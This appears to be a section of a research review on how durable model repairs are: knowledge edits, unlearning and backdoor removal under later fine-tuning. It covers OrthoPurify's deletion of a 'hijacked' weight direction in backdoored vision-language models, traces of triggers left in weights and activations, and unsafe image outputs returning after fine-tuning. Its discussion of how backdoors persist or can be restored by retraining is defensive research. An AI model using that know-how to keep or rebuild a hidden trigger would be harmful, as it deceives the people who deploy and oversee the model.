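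Another edit was meant to stop the generator producing unsafe images. On 50 risky prompts, it reduced the number of unsafe images from 10 to 2. Training an adapter on the comics raised the number to 11, and full fine-tuning raised it to 8. The full fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the generator's separate safety filter blocked seven images before fine-tuning and none afterwards, so some of the additional unsafe images may have been ones the filter would previously have caught. This cannot fully explain the adapter result, where unsafe images rose by nine while blocked ones fell by only three.

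### Decay and return

An edit can stop working without the old behaviour coming back. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a model originally gave Paris as the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. An edit changed the answer to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning it became London. In another case the original answer came back, and a count of failed edits includes both outcomes.

If fine-tuning makes a repaired classifier give a new wrong answer to triggered images, the owner loses accuracy on those images, but an attacker who wanted one particular answer does not regain control. The unsafe images are a clearer case of the old behaviour returning, because the generator again produced what the edit had suppressed.

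Repairs may also decay more slowly than edited facts do. Changing a fact to a false one conflicts with everything else the model has learned about the subject. Making the model respond to a triggered image as it already responds to a clean copy creates no such conflict, so later training is less likely to reverse it. Later training may be more likely to reverse the removal of a shortcut. If the owner of the skin classifier later trained it on more photographs in which only benign lesions have coloured patches, training would reward it for using the patches again, and the shortcut could return even if the repair had removed every trace of it.

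### Traces in weights and activations

Some researchers test for leftover information without retraining the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers can still read forgotten data from a model's activations after apparently successful unlearning. The amount of information shared by the original and unlearned models correlated with the unlearned model's vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the data. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that particular attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, stayed active in models that had forgotten something only superficially.

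*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights of a backdoored model with those of a model fine-tuned on clean data. Most directions nearly matched, but one was almost perpendicular to anything in the clean model. Removing that direction from the backdoored model's weight change eliminated the backdoor. Keeping only that direction produced a weak backdoor, so it was necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient for a strong one.

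They then measured how much of this direction survived other repairs. Clean fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and two other pruning methods all left at least 93% of its energy, or squared length. Their own method, OrthoPurify, left at most 17%. It finds the direction by training a reference model on 64 clean examples for eight steps, then deletes it from the weight change:

W′ = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

Here ΔW is the change since pretraining, and the columns of D are the suspicious directions. In the main experiments, attack success fell to zero in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack.

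The energy measure favours a method designed to delete those directions. It also does not track the behaviour closely. Fine-Pruning cut the success of one attack from 99.4% to 0.6%, although the fine-tuned weights still contained most of the direction. The backdoor may have been dormant and easy to restore, or changes elsewhere may have made the direction harmless.

A trace of a trigger in a repaired model does not show that the unwanted behaviour remains. Khilar found that the weights that reveal a trigger need not be the ones that make the backdoor work, and a model may detect a phrase without doing anything unwanted. Unwanted behaviour can also occur without the trace. In the earlier study of activation steering, a behaviour largely returned without the deleted direction being restored.

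### A comparison that is still missing

No study seems to have compared rank-one edits, direction deletion and fine-tuning on the same relearning test. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compares editors with unlearning methods and finds that the editors AlphaEdit and WISE do well, but it tests robustness with reworded questions and larger numbers of facts, not retraining. Min and colleagues compared fine-tuning with pruning, but not with rank-one edits or direction deletion. Yang, Zhou and colleagues compared a form of direction deletion with clean fine-tuning and pruning, but their main evidence about what remains is the energy left in the weights.

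The low attack success rates after rank-one edits and NEEDLE therefore do not establish whether those repairs would resist relearning. There is some reason to doubt that a single-layer edit would, because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged. If those layers detect the trigger, they will continue to do so. In the toy model, this is the same as setting a to 0 and leaving b at 3. Direction deletion usually changes many layers, which might make the old route harder to rebuild. But training can still change the weights, and if bad examples reward output along the deleted direction, the gradient will start to restore it.
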